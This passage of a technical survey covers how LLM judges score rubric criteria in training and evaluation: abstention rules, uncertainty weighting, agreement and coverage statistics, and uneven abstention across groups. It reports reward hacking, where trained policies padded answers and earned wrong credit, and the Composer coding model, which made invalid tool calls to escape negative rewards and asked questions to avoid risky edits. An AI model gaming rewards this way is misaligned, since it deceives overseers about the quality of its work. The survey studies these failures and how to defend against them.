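The damage depended more on which answers were rejected than on how many. At a milder threshold, two judges accepted as many answers as the answer key did, but Llama still lost 38 and 42 percent of these capitals. With equally strict random rejections, it lost only 4 to 5 percent. For a rubric under the zero rule, scattered abstentions may therefore do little lasting harm. But if a judge regularly abstains on one kind of correct content, such as citations to sources behind a paywall, the policy may learn to leave that content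 out.

### How policies game rubric rewards

Policies exploit rubrics even when judges never abstain. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports that medical training raised a model's rubric score but lowered its performance on separate physician criteria. The study looked for the cause by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases. Naming a specific item without analyzing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. If their weights are equal, a reminder to drink water adds as much to the weighted sum as a correct decision about urgent care, so the policy can raise its reward more easily with the reminder.

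The trained model wrote four times as much as it had before training. Its answer to "My baby has a fever" ran to 10,900 characters and failed both physician criteria, one of which required that the referral not be buried in text. Two judges that graded without a rubric preferred the untrained model's medical answers in 66 and 94 percent of comparisons, though both preferred the trained model in writing tasks. Shortening the medical answers by 42 percent hardly helped. A judge that can abstain might well do so when it can't find a decision in such a long answer, and the skip rule would then remove the criterion that matters most.

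In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a policy's new credit was wrong. Every 25 training steps, they had three stronger judges check the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the share of this credit that all three rejected rose from 39 to 65 percent on medical prompts and from 63 to 75 percent on science prompts. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15 and 28 percent, with no upward trend. About a third of the wrong awards were for content that the response only implied or left out. Those criteria should have been marked "unmet", so an option to abstain would help only if the judge didn't use it in place of "unmet".

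Better verdicts didn't solve the whole problem. On medical prompts, judges with the rubric preferred the model trained with GPT-OSS-120B 85.8 percent of the time, but without it, the same judges preferred the untrained model 78.4 percent of the time. Criteria that reward a response for including something accounted for 90 percent of the rubrics' weight, and those that check for errors or unwanted content accounted for only 9 percent.

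Criteria can be missing from a reward without harming training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) removes a random part of each rubric at every training step, which reduces reward hacking and works best when 30 to 50 percent of the criteria are removed. The policy can't influence which criteria are removed at random, but it can cause a judge to abstain by making a criterion hard to judge, and it may gain from doing so.

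No published study appears to have measured whether a policy learns to write responses that make a rubric judge abstain on individual criteria. A direct test would train two copies of a model with the same judge, one under the skip rule and one under the zero rule, and compare how often the judge abstains during training. Yue and Vance's results give some reason to expect an effect. A preference for long answers spread to new questions in all eight runs that tested it, although wrong credit for single answers hardly spread. Like length, vagueness is a feature of writing that a policy can apply to any question.

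The closest documented case is Composer, a coding model in the programming tool Cursor. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the model was trained on the reactions of real users. The developers at first discarded every example with an invalid tool call, such as a malformed command to read a file. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, and so avoided negative rewards. The developers fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures, in effect applying a worst-case rule instead of dropping the examples.

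The developers had more trouble with a second habit. Part of the reward depended on Composer's edits, and Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of attempting risky edits. Penalizing every question would have been a mistake, because some requests are ambiguous. Through monitoring, the developers noticed that the rate of edits was falling, and they changed the reward function to stabilize it. They give no figures for how often either behavior occurred.

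## Weighting or filtering unreliable criteria in training

Even when a judge returns a verdict on every criterion, some verdicts may be too unreliable to train on. Uncertainty-aware rubric weighting (October 2026) gives doubtful verdicts less weight in the reward. RAR^2 (November 2026) drops a doubtful criterion for all responses to the same prompt.

### A weight from six wordings

In *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty*, Pan and colleagues build on the six wordings described earlier, with $\hat v$ as the share that return "met". The majority is the verdict. To turn the split into a weight, they compare it with about 2,000 labelled verdicts from 200 prompts. For each labelled verdict, with $v_i^*$ as the correct label, they compute the distance

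$$s_i = \lvert \hat v_i - v_i^* \rvert,$$

which is 0 if all six wordings were right and 1 if all six were wrong. A new majority verdict $u$ (1 for met, 0 for unmet, with ties counting as met) then gets the weight

$$\tilde w = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s_i \ge \lvert \hat v - u \rvert\}}{N+1},$$

where $N$ is the number of labelled verdicts. This is a conformal p-value. It is roughly the share of labelled verdicts whose distance is at least as large as the new verdict's would be if the majority were right.

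Suppose the 2,000 labelled verdicts look like this (the counts are invented):

| Wordings that were wrong | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled verdicts | 1,400 | 200 | 100 | 60 | 60 | 80 | 100 |

If five wordings of a new criterion return "met" and one returns "unmet", the distance is 1/6. Of the labelled verdicts, 600 have a distance at least that large, so the weight is 601/2,001, or 0.30. A four-to-two split gets a weight of 0.20, and a tie gets 0.15. A unanimous verdict always gets 1, because every labelled verdict has a distance of at least 0.

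The weight differs from the probability that the verdict is right. In the example, the majority was right in 200 of the 280 labelled verdicts that split five to one, or 71 percent. The weight is much lower because such splits are unusual for this judge. If the judge were more often both unanimous and right, the same split would get an even lower weight.

Pan and colleagues score a response by adding up the weights of the criteria it meets and dividing by the sum of all the weights. The formula assumes that the criteria are equally important to begin with. If the rubric's author has already set weights, a developer would have to multiply those by Pan and colleagues' weights.

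Their theorem limits how often the method discounts a good verdict. If the labelled and new verdicts are exchangeable, then for every $\alpha$

$$P(\tilde w \le \alpha \text{ and the verdict is correct}) \le \alpha.$$

Therefore, at most 30 percent of all verdicts can be both correct and weighted at 0.30 or less. In the example, the share is at most 18 percent.

As Pan and colleagues point out, the theorem doesn't guarantee that wrong verdicts get low weights. The 100 verdicts that were wrong under all six wordings would each get the full weight of 1. The theorem also applies only to the weights before the division. If the judge splits five to one on every criterion, all the weights are 0.30, the division cancels them out, and the response gets the same score as if the judge had been certain throughout.

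### When the weights differ between responses

Suppose two responses each meet three of four criteria and fail the fourth. For the first response, every verdict is unanimous, so it scores 0.75. For the second, one of the six wordings finds that it meets the fourth criterion. Its score depends on how the developer treats that split:

| Treatment of the split verdict | Score of the second response |
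|---|---|
| Majority verdict at full weight | 0.75 |
| Share of wordings that return "met" (1/6) | 0.79 |
| Calibrated probability of "met" (0.29) | 0.82 |
| Uncertainty-aware weight (0.30) | 0.91 |
| Skip rule | 1.00 |

The second response deserves some extra credit, because verdicts with this split are wrong 29 percent of the time in the example. But the uncertainty-aware weight adds more than twice as much credit as the calibrated probability does. The weight shrinks the denominator, so it acts as a milder version of the skip rule and creates a similar incentive to make failures hard to judge.

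The two scores also no longer measure the same thing, because the fourth criterion makes up a quarter of the first score and only an eleventh of the second. A developer could avoid this by averaging the criterion's weight over all responses to the prompt and using that average for every response.

### Soft weights compared with abstention

Pan and colleagues compared their weights with two versions of outright abstention that use the same six votes. One uses a single conformal cutoff, and the other uses a separate cutoff for each of six ranges of $\hat v$. The table shows how often, in percent, the total score picked the response that people preferred, averaged over three judges: DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen 3.8 Max and GLM 5.3.

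| Benchmark | Pairs | Equal weights | One cutoff | Six cutoffs | Uncertainty weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RubricBench | 1,147 | 79.1 | 79.8 | 80.3 | 81.3 |
| ResearchQA | 169 | 62.4 | 64.5 | 65.7 | 69.0 |
| RM-Bench | 387 | 73.5 | 74.8 | 75.5 | 77.8 |
| RewardBench, hard chats | 456 | 76.9 | 78.4 | 78.9 | 80.3 |
| RewardBench 2, precise instructions | 480 | 67.8 | 71.4 | 72.5 | 75.0 |

The soft weights did best with every judge on every benchmark, which makes sense because a verdict from a split vote still carries some information. Their margin over abstention is modest, though. On ResearchQA, the 3.3-point lead over six cutoffs amounts to five or six pairs. Both abstention methods used a fixed error level of 10 percent, and another level might have narrowed the gap.

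Some of the gain over equal weights may come from breaking ties. With equal weights, two responses that meet the same number of criteria tie, and a tie earns half credit. Unequal weights break most of these ties, so they raise accuracy if they are even slightly informative.

In the ablations, the weights mattered more than the majority vote. With DeepSeek on ResearchQA, taking the majority verdict across six wordings but keeping equal weights raised accuracy from 63.3 to 64.5 percent. Using the verdict from a single wording, with weights calibrated on two wordings, gave 64.8 percent. The full method reached 69.8 percent. Most of the improvement appeared with a few wordings, so a developer may not need all six.

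Weighting may do little to make up for a poor rubric. When Pan and colleagues replaced RubricBench's human-checked rubrics with ones written by a model, DeepSeek's accuracy under equal weights fell from 78.0 to 50.1 percent, about the same as guessing. Uncertainty weights raised it to only 51.5 percent.

The differences were larger in training. Pan and colleagues trained two small policies for 150 steps on 2,000 prompts, with a 32-billion-parameter judge from the same model family. Arena-Hard measures how often the policy's response beats one from an early version of GPT-4, and GPQA-Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions.

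| Reward | Qwen 3 8B, Arena-Hard | Qwen 3 8B, GPQA | GLM 4 9B, Arena-Hard | GLM 4 9B, GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 61.9 | 55.1 | 30.0 | 33.3 |
| One cutoff | 68.4 | 60.1 | 41.1 | 42.4 |
| Six cutoffs | 69.8 | 62.6 | 42.4 | 43.4 |
| Uncertainty weights | 76.5 | 65.7 | 48.7 | 50.0 |

These effects are surprisingly large for a change in aggregation that improved rankings by 2 to 7 points. They are consistent across both policies, but the published tables give one figure per method and no spread between training runs. The GPQA evaluation also applies the skip rule, since its accuracy leaves out responses without a readable answer. If one reward led to more unreadable answers than another, the comparison would be biased.

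Like the earlier guarantees, the theorem becomes less dependable as training changes the policy, so Pan and colleagues suggest recalibrating periodically.

### Probabilities in place of verdicts

A developer can also leave the weights alone and account for the judge's doubt by scoring the criterion with the judge's probability of "met" instead of 0 or 1. The denominator then stays the same for every response. Lv and colleagues, whose reward accepts such values, note that they need not be calibrated. If they aren't, the weighted sum is no longer the expected total.

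*How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (November 2026) examines what happens when judges are more decisive on some criteria than on others. Its raw score for a criterion is $D = \log P(\text{yes}) - \log P(\text{no})$, and the criterion's gain is the difference between the average scores of responses that meet it and responses that don't:

$$\Delta_k = E[D_k \mid \text{met}] - E[D_k \mid \text{unmet}].$$

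Suppose a judge averages +12 and −12 on a format criterion but +3 and −3 on a tone criterion, and both criteria have the same nominal weight. The gains, or differences between the two averages, are 24 and 6, so format affects the total four times as much as tone. Mistral-7B's gains on the PointRubric dataset averaged 22, with a standard deviation of about 9.

The study used the true labels to rescale the scores so that every criterion had the same gain. This lowered the share of response groups that Mistral ranked entirely correctly from 75.3 to 70.3 percent, partly because dividing by a small gain magnifies the noise in that criterion's scores. The judge's hesitation on unclear criteria therefore carried useful information, which supports the idea behind uncertainty weights.

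The study's own method clips the scores to limit how far one extreme score can shift the total. It finds a typical low and a typical high score among all the scores for a prompt's responses, and moves any score outside that range to the nearer end. The first two columns below give the percentage of PointRubric groups ranked entirely correctly. The last gives the WritingBench score of Mistral-7B after training with Qwen3.6-27B as the judge, averaged over three runs.

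| Form of the verdict | Mistral-7B as judge | Qwen3.6-27B as judge | WritingBench after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 31.4 | 62.8 | not trained |
| Probability | 74.6 | 85.1 | 48.5 |
| Raw score | 75.3 | 84.9 | 45.8 |
| Clipped score | 77.2 | 85.4 | 52.2 |

The untrained model scored 43.3 on WritingBench. Yes-or-no verdicts rank badly here largely because they produce many ties, and a tie between two unequal responses counts as an error. The stronger judge still picked a best response 95.0 percent of the time with yes-or-no verdicts, compared with 96.6 percent with probabilities. Probabilities are often nearly the same as yes-or-no verdicts. In one group, 23 of Mistral's 24 probabilities were almost exactly 0 or 1.

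### Separating judge noise from real differences

A criterion is useful in training only if its verdicts differ between responses for a good reason. Yin and colleagues, who developed RAR^2, check this with the $K$ repeated verdicts described earlier, which come out "met" with probability $q$ for a given response. Across the responses to a prompt, the variance of a single verdict has two parts:

$$\operatorname{Var}(v) = \operatorname{Var}(q) + E[q(1-q)].$$

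The first part comes from stable differences between responses, and the second is judge noise. Averaging $K$ verdicts divides only the noise by $K$. The reliability of the average is the share of its variance that comes from stable differences:

$$\rho_K = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(q)}{\operatorname{Var}(q) + E[q(1-q)]/K} = \frac{K\phi}{1+(K-1)\phi}.$$

Here $\phi$ is the reliability of a single verdict. The right-hand side is the Spearman–Brown formula, which psychologists have used since 1910 to predict how much more reliable a test becomes when it is lengthened.

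In the table, half of the responses to a prompt have one value of $q$ and half have another.

| Values of $q$ | Variance from responses | Variance from noise | Reliability of five verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.74 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |

With one verdict per response, the three criteria are indistinguishable because each has a pass rate of one half and a variance of 0.25. Only judging the same response several times can show that the verdicts on the last criterion are random.

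Yin and colleagues use 16 responses per prompt and five verdicts per response, which is too few to estimate $\rho_K$ precisely. So they fit a statistical model to the counts and compute the probability that $\rho_K$ is at least one half. At that level, real differences are at least as large as the remaining noise. If the probability is below 0.55, they drop the criterion for all 16 responses and divide each response's score by the remaining positive weight.

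This is the common mask from the earlier four-response example, and it has the same drawback that it can also erase a clear failure.

### Why thin evidence keeps a criterion

The model starts from a cautious assumption about $\phi$ that gives a criterion only a 48 percent probability of adequate reliability before any verdicts arrive. Without an exception, the 0.55 threshold would remove a criterion about which nothing is known. Yin and colleagues therefore keep every criterion if fewer than three responses have a complete set of verdicts when the time limit expires, since a slow server is not evidence that a criterion is noisy. They also keep any criterion with an absolute weight of at least 8, and they restore the whole rubric if the gate would leave no positive weight.

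Dropping too many criteria lowers performance. On HealthBench, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy scored 46.2 without a gate. With the threshold at 0.40, the gate removed under 2 percent of the criteria and the score was 46.7. The score rose to 49.7 at 0.55 but fell to 44.6 at 0.70, where the gate removed 26 percent of the criteria.

The judge is inconsistent on far more criteria than the gate removes. On HealthBench, over 40 percent of criteria were unstable during training, meaning roughly that the judge contradicted itself on more than a quarter of the responses. Many of these criteria still pass the gate because real differences between responses are larger than the noise.

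### What the gate adds

Yin and colleagues trained on three benchmarks of expert-written rubrics in medicine, finance, law and other professions, and averaged the results over five test sets. The ordinary reward also averaged five verdicts, so the extra judging doesn't explain the gains.

| Training reward | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| All criteria | 30.6 | 43.9 |
| More weight on criteria that differ between responses | 32.1 | 45.6 |
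| RAR^2 | 33.7 | 47.5 |

The gains over the ordinary reward are 3.1 and 3.7 points. Removing the same share of criteria at random lowered the smaller model's average to 27.3, so it matters which criteria are removed. Random removal helped in *Rubric Dropout*, but that method draws a new selection at every step, whereas Yin and colleagues removed the same criteria throughout training, so the policy never learned from them. A simpler gate, which estimates the variances directly and ignores the uncertainty of the estimate, averaged 33.2, so most of the benefit is available without the statistical model.

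With this method, a rubric of 12 criteria requires 960 verdicts per prompt, which the judge can produce in parallel. Yin and colleagues report that training took less than 3 percent longer than with the ordinary reward, which needs just as many verdicts. Raising $K$ from five to seven brought almost no improvement.

Verdicts that are reliable in this sense can still be wrong. Greedy decoding (always choosing the most likely token) made the judge more stable but lowered its agreement with experts, so a developer who selected for stability alone would pick the worse judge. Yin and colleagues instead keep the judge at high reasoning effort and filter out the remaining noise.

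They also report that RAR^2 raised agreement between the training signal and experts to over 95 percent, but this figure is hard to interpret. On legal and financial tasks, with gpt-oss-120b as the judge, confusions between "met" and "unmet" fell from 27.8 to 1.8 percent of all decisions. The gate dropped only 15 percent of the decisions, so dropping alone can't explain the 26-point fall. Either the verdicts or the expert labels must also have differed between the two comparisons. When experts labelled decisions for RAR^2, they had "drop" as an extra option.

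A blind comparison by experts is more convincing, especially since gpt-oss-120b was the judge in both training and testing. The experts preferred the RAR^2 policy on 72 of 100 medical questions and the ordinary policy on 9. On legal and financial questions, they preferred the RAR^2 policy 79 to 18.

Yin and colleagues switch the gate off for evaluation and score every response on the full rubric. The gate's choices depend on the current policy's responses, so two policies evaluated with it could face different criteria. A criterion that every response meets provides no training signal, but it still belongs in a measure of quality. The full rubric can also show whether a policy got worse on criteria the gate left out during training.

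### Dropping responses on which judges disagree

Where RAR^2 removes a criterion, a method called RaRE removes a response. Liu, Harrington and colleagues describe it in *Judging the Judges* (October 2026), which is unrelated to the 2024 paper of the same name. Two judges each read the whole rubric and rate the response from 1 to 5. The reward weights each judge's expected rating by its confidence,

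$$c = \frac{1}{1+\text{variance of the judge's rating}}.$$

Suppose one judge assigns all its probability to a rating of 4, while the other splits its probability evenly between 2 and 4. The second judge's expected rating is 3, its variance is 1 and its confidence is 0.5. The combined rating is (4 + 0.5 · 3)/1.5 = 3.67, compared with a plain average of 3.5.

If the judges' ratings are too far apart, RaRE replaces the response's reward with the mean reward of the other responses, so its advantage is 0. The table shows HealthBench scores for policies trained from Qwen3-4B-Base, which scored 0.257 before training.

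| Judges | Without dropping | With dropping |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini and DeepSeek, plain average | 0.307 | 0.347 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, weighted by confidence | 0.330 | 0.364 |

The best single judge led to a score of 0.339, so confidence weights alone did worse than choosing the right judge. With dropping, both pairs did better than any single judge. On GPQA-Diamond, the best version led to 0.412 and the best single judge to 0.406, which is not a significant difference.

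The result is sensitive to the cutoff. On a subset of HealthBench, the trained model scored 0.314 with no responses dropped, 0.273 with 2 percent dropped, 0.330 with 5 percent and 0.251 with 14 percent. Dropping 2 percent has no obvious reason to hurt when dropping 5 percent helps, so some of these differences may be chance variation between training runs. The published confidence intervals for HealthBench come from resampling and don't cover that variation.

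Dropping responses on which judges disagree may also lead the policy to write more of them, the same risk described for unscored responses. The paper itself warns that the filter could remove cases where one judge correctly flags a safety problem that the other missed.

### Subjective criteria lose influence first

A split vote may mean that a criterion is badly worded, or that it covers something on which reasonable people differ. Neither uncertainty weights nor RAR^2 distinguishes between these cases. Suppose a rubric has four factual criteria with unanimous verdicts and one tone criterion on which the judge splits five to one. With the weights from the earlier example, tone falls from 20 percent of the score to 7 percent. If the same happens on most prompts, the policy gains little reward from improving its tone, although the rubric's author considered tone as important as each of the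 facts.

The results so far don't suggest that this does much harm overall, since RAR^2 improved both full-rubric scores and expert preferences, but average scores can rise even if tone gets worse. A more direct test would report separate scores for the criteria that the gate removed most often. The exemption for heavily weighted criteria offers some protection if the rubric writer gives high weights to the criteria that must be kept.

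Other methods can push a criterion aside even when the judge is perfectly reliable. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, extend the Rasch model with a discrimination $a_i$ for each criterion:

$$P(\text{met}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a_i(\theta-b_i)}}.$$

In this model, the evaluator weights each verdict by its criterion's discrimination when estimating a response's quality $\theta$. A network predicts difficulty and discrimination from the prompt and the criterion's text, and keeps learning as the policy changes. When only the most informative half of the criteria were judged, the method's average score over four datasets was within 0.1 points of training on full rubrics. But like the Rasch model, it assumes one underlying quality. If tone has little to do with factual accuracy, a tone criterion gets a low discrimination in a mostly factual rubric,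 even if the criterion is clear.

It may be better to repair an unreliable criterion than to discount it. Lv and colleagues tested this on criteria that depend on one another by writing the missing conditions into them and training on the plain weighted sum. This raised the average score from 66.5 to 70.2. Their soft gate, applied to the original wording, reached 73.3, so rewriting alone achieved more than half of that gain. A developer could use the votes from either method to find the criteria on which the judge most often contradicts itself, then rewrite them before the next training run.

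## Checking and reporting a judge that abstains

Evaluators usually check a judge by comparing its verdicts with human labels for the same cases. If the judge or the human can abstain, the evaluator also has to decide how to count abstentions. This choice can raise or lower the judge's measured accuracy even when the verdicts stay the same.

### Agreement when either side can abstain

Rao and Callison-Burch illustrate this with 100 invented cases:

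| | Judge: met | Judge: unmet | Judge: abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human: met | 30 | 10 | 5 |
| Human: unmet | 10 | 20 | 5 |
| Human: abstains | 5 | 5 | 10 |

Accuracy is the share of cases in which the two labels match. Cohen's kappa adjusts it for matches that would occur by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1-p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of matches. The chance level, $p_e$, is the share that would match if the judge and the human each used every label as often as they do now, but independently of each other.

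If the evaluator excludes every case with an abstention, 70 cases remain, and the labels match in 50 of them. The judge and the human each label 40 of the 70 "met", so $p_e$ is (40/70)² + (30/70)² = 0.510. Kappa is then 5/12, which the paper prints as 0.416. The evaluator can instead count abstentions as "unmet" or keep them as a third label.

| Treatment of abstentions | Cases | Accuracy | Kappa | Question it answers |
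|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclude | 70 | 0.714 | 0.416 | When both give a verdict, do they agree? |
| Count as unmet | 100 | 0.700 | 0.394 | Do they agree on which cases are met? |
| Keep as a third label | 100 | 0.600 | 0.370 | Do they also agree on when to abstain? |

The first row suits an evaluator who sends every abstention to a person. The second suits one who scores positive criteria under the zero rule. The third also measures whether the judge and the human abstain on the same cases. Each abstains on 20 cases, but only 10 are the same.

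The three kappas are close in this example, but they can be far apart. Suppose people label 50 responses as met and 50 as unmet and never abstain. The judge gets 45 of the met responses right and 5 wrong. It gets 15 of the unmet responses right and 5 wrong, and abstains on the other 30. Kappa is 0.65 if the evaluator excludes the abstentions, 0.80 if they count as unmet and 0.38 if they stay a third label. Counting them as unmet gives the highest kappa because all 30 abstentions then count as correct verdicts.

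Medical researchers have the same problem with inconclusive test results. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies*, a review of methods, describes a six-cell table for when only the test can be inconclusive and a nine-cell table for when the reference can be too. It also cites advice to put invalid results in a separate table, much as an evaluator should separate failed calls from a judge's abstentions. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* recommends a conservative rule called "intention to diagnose", which counts every inconclusive result as an error. In the 100-case example, people gave a verdict on 80 cases and the judge got 50 of them right, so its accuracy under this rule is 62.5 percent.

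Even without abstentions, a judge can have high accuracy and still be useless. *PowerBench* (2026), a study of how models respond to requests that would shift power, had people check its judge on 60 responses. Most annotators considered 6 of them harmful, and the judge flagged none. It agreed with the majority on 90 percent of the responses, but kappa was 0. Some of the six may be debatable, since the annotators often disagreed among themselves (their kappa was 0.42), but a judge that never flags harm is still no use for detecting it.

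Kappa doesn't show which way a judge errs. Swapping the judge's false passes and false fails leaves kappa unchanged, so Rao and Callison-Burch recommend publishing the full table of counts. Adding several correlation coefficients doesn't help, because Pearson's, Spearman's and Kendall's are equal for met-or-unmet verdicts. They generally differ if an abstention counts as a value halfway between the two verdicts, but the results then depend on that arbitrary value.

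An evaluator also has to choose whether to pool the criteria when measuring agreement. Rao and Callison-Burch give the example of one criterion that responses meet 80 percent of the time, with a kappa of 0.9, and another that they meet 5 percent of the time, with a kappa of 0.2. The two kappas average 0.55, but kappa for the pooled verdicts is well above 0.8, largely because it credits the judge for distinguishing a criterion that is usually met from one that usually isn't. If the judge abstains mainly on the harder criterion, excluding abstentions makes the pooled kappa even less informative about that criterion.

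Almost none of the 24 papers in Rao and Callison-Burch's audit present their handling of abstentions as a deliberate choice. Of the systems in those papers, 11 mainly concern graded scores, 7 comparisons of two responses, only 3 yes-or-no verdicts, and the other 3 panels or several kinds of label. MT-Bench is one of the clearer cases, since it reports agreement both with and without ties. RAGAS, a set of metrics for answers based on retrieved documents, mentions "insufficient information" in its prompts but doesn't report such answers separately.

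### Why accuracy needs coverage beside it

A judge can raise its measured accuracy by abstaining on hard cases. Suppose 40 of the 70 cases in which both the judge and a human gave a verdict are easy, and the judge gets 36 of them right. On the other 30 it does no better than chance and gets 14 right. If it now abstains on those 30, its accuracy rises from 71 to 90 percent, although its verdicts on the remaining cases haven't changed. Its coverage of the 80 cases with a human verdict falls from 87.5 to 50 percent, and the share of those 80 that it gets right falls from 62.5 to 45 percent.

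In *Who Gets Counted?*, Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026) found almost exactly this pattern when they had several tools infer the race of North Carolina voters from their names and compared the answers with the voters' self-reported race.

| Tool | Coverage | Accuracy on labelled voters | Correct, share of all voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 50.5% | 89.3% | 45.1% |
| pyethnicity, a small specialized model | 100% | 78.5% | 78.5% |

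On the voters that both tools labelled, pyethnicity was right 90.0 percent of the time and Haiku 89.3 percent, although Haiku looks more accurate when coverage is ignored. When pyethnicity labelled only as many voters as Haiku did, starting with those it was most confident about, its accuracy was 94.1 percent. An evaluator can compare two judges in the same two ways, on shared cases and at equal coverage. Risk-coverage curves extend the second comparison to every threshold.

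*HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for tools that detect invented citations, publishes each tool's coverage because a tool could otherwise get perfect precision by abstaining on everything. For one tool, excluding abstentions raised the share of invented citations it caught from 82.0 to 99.2 percent and hardly changed its false alarms.

Gains from abstaining may also disappear on new data. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) used a panel of judges to predict the results of A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product on real users, and accepted only predictions with a clear majority. A test planned in advance on held-out data showed that such gains can easily fail to transfer. Published accuracy should therefore be measured on cases that weren't used to set the threshold.

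Coverage is hard to interpret if it combines different kinds of missing verdict. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) asked judges which of two passages was more relevant to a medical query. Of 1,000 calls to Claude Sonnet 4.5, 583 returned a verdict, 249 were refusals and 168 returned unreadable output. Counting every missing verdict as a formatting error would give an error rate of 41.7 percent, but the rate was 22.4 percent among the calls that Sonnet didn't refuse. Better output instructions might fix the formatting errors but probably not the refusals.

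An abstention may come from the software around the judge rather than the judge itself. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) examined 33 cases in which a fact-checking system wrongly answered "not enough information". The judge had declined to decide in 15 of them, and a software rule had overridden its verdict in the other 18. A larger judge wouldn't necessarily reduce the judge's own abstentions, since models with 27 and 122 billion parameters abstained on more of the decidable claims than one with 9 billion.

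Missing verdicts can go unnoticed for a long time. Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026), in *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, used Claude to score several Portuguese-language models and found that it refused to score two of the six safety questions, whatever the model had answered. The safety averages were therefore based on four questions. The same had happened in all eight of the project's earlier evaluation files, and none of the reports mentioned it. The refusals affected every model equally, so they didn't favor any of them, but readers couldn't tell that the averages covered only four questions. The project now reports the number of scored questions beside every average.

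### Comparing systems with different abstention rates

Suppose two systems, P and Q, answer the same 100 prompts, and a judge grades each response on one criterion. The judge abstains on 5 of P's responses and 25 of Q's. The 25 prompts where it abstains on Q include all 5 where it abstains on P.

| System | Met | Unmet | Abstained | Skip rule | Zero rule | 75 prompts judged for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
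| P | 62 | 33 | 5 | 65% | 62% | 72% |
| Q | 52 | 23 | 25 | 69% | 52% | 69% |

Q leads under the skip rule and P leads under the zero rule, partly because the judge abstained on Q's responses to 20 prompts where it decided on P's. P met the criterion on only 8 of those prompts, compared with 54 of the shared prompts, so they were apparently harder. The skip rule removed them from Q's score but not from P's. On the shared prompts, P leads by only two responses.

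Publishing both totals shows readers that the ranking depends on the abstentions. P's pass rate could be anywhere from 62 to 67 percent, and Q's from 52 to 77 percent, depending on the true verdicts for the cases where the judge abstained. Labelling a random sample of Q's abstentions would narrow Q's range the most, and the correction that Lee and colleagues recommend can allow for wrong verdicts in the cases the judge did decide. With a full rubric, the evaluator can compare the two responses to each prompt only on the criteria that the judge decided for both.

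A comparison on shared cases can still mislead, because a system's writing affects which cases the judge can decide. If Q's worst answers are too vague to judge, removing them from the comparison helps Q. Bellibatlu and colleagues had a similar problem when measuring how often a judge gives the same verdict under reworded instructions. They repeated the analysis on the 187 of 250 medical items that three Claude judges had all answered, and the estimates moved by less than 0.01. But rewording can cause a refusal, so they also calculated worst-case bounds, which showed that Sonnet's agreement between wordings could be anywhere from 0.49 to 0.75.

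Abstention rates for each system can also expose a faulty judge. *RefusalBench* (2026) measures how often models refuse biology research questions. In a follow-up test, one judge, Writer's Palmyra X5, labelled 58.1 percent of responses "non-responsive", compared with 17.3 and 10.5 percent for two other judges on the same responses. A manual check found that the affected responses contained long technical answers from Mistral's models, Amazon's Nova Pro and DeepSeek R1. The original scoring rule counted "non-responsive" as a refusal, so it would have recorded the judge's failures as refusals by those models. The follow-up test dropped that label from its definition of refusal.

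Abstention rates by criterion are just as useful. If a judge abstains on 2 percent of verdicts overall but on 40 percent of those for one criterion, the evaluator probably needs to rewrite that criterion or supply missing evidence.

### Uneven abstention across groups

Abstaining can make a classifier more accurate on average while accuracy for some groups improves less or even falls. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa et al., 2020) showed this on five datasets, before LLM judges existed. On MultiNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the sentence pairs were grouped by correct answer and by whether they contained a negation. When the model abstained on the half of the pairs it was least confident about, accuracy rose from 65 to 75 percent in the worst group and from 77 to 95 percent in the next-worst. On CelebA, a set of photographs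 labelled by hair color, the worst group's accuracy fell as the model abstained more.

The cause was that the models had learned shortcuts, such as treating negation words as a sign of contradiction, and remained confident when those shortcuts failed in the worst groups. A confidence threshold therefore removed fewer of the errors in those groups. Abstaining helped every group when Jones and colleagues used models trained to be about equally accurate across groups. An LLM judge could have the same problem if, for example, it is confidently wrong about text in an unfamiliar dialect.

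In Pipal and colleagues' study, Haiku left 75.0 percent of Black voters unlabelled, compared with 67.5 percent of White voters, 29.4 percent of Asian voters and 18.2 percent of Hispanic voters. The White voters in the sample were on average 4.3 years older than the Black voters, but Haiku's labels implied a gap of about 10.3 years. Its abstentions caused 4.4 of the 6 extra years, mainly because it answered "Unknown" more often for older Black voters. Weighting each racial group back to its proper size wouldn't fix this, because the unlabelled voters differed from the labelled voters in the same group.

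A judge's refusal rate can also depend on the topic. In Bellibatlu and colleagues' tests, Sonnet refused 24.7 percent of calls about medical passages but none about general facts or the coherence of summaries. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 5.1 percent of the same medical calls and Claude Haiku 4.5 refused none, so the topic alone doesn't explain the refusals. A benchmark that dropped Sonnet's refusals would give medicine less weight than its designers intended.

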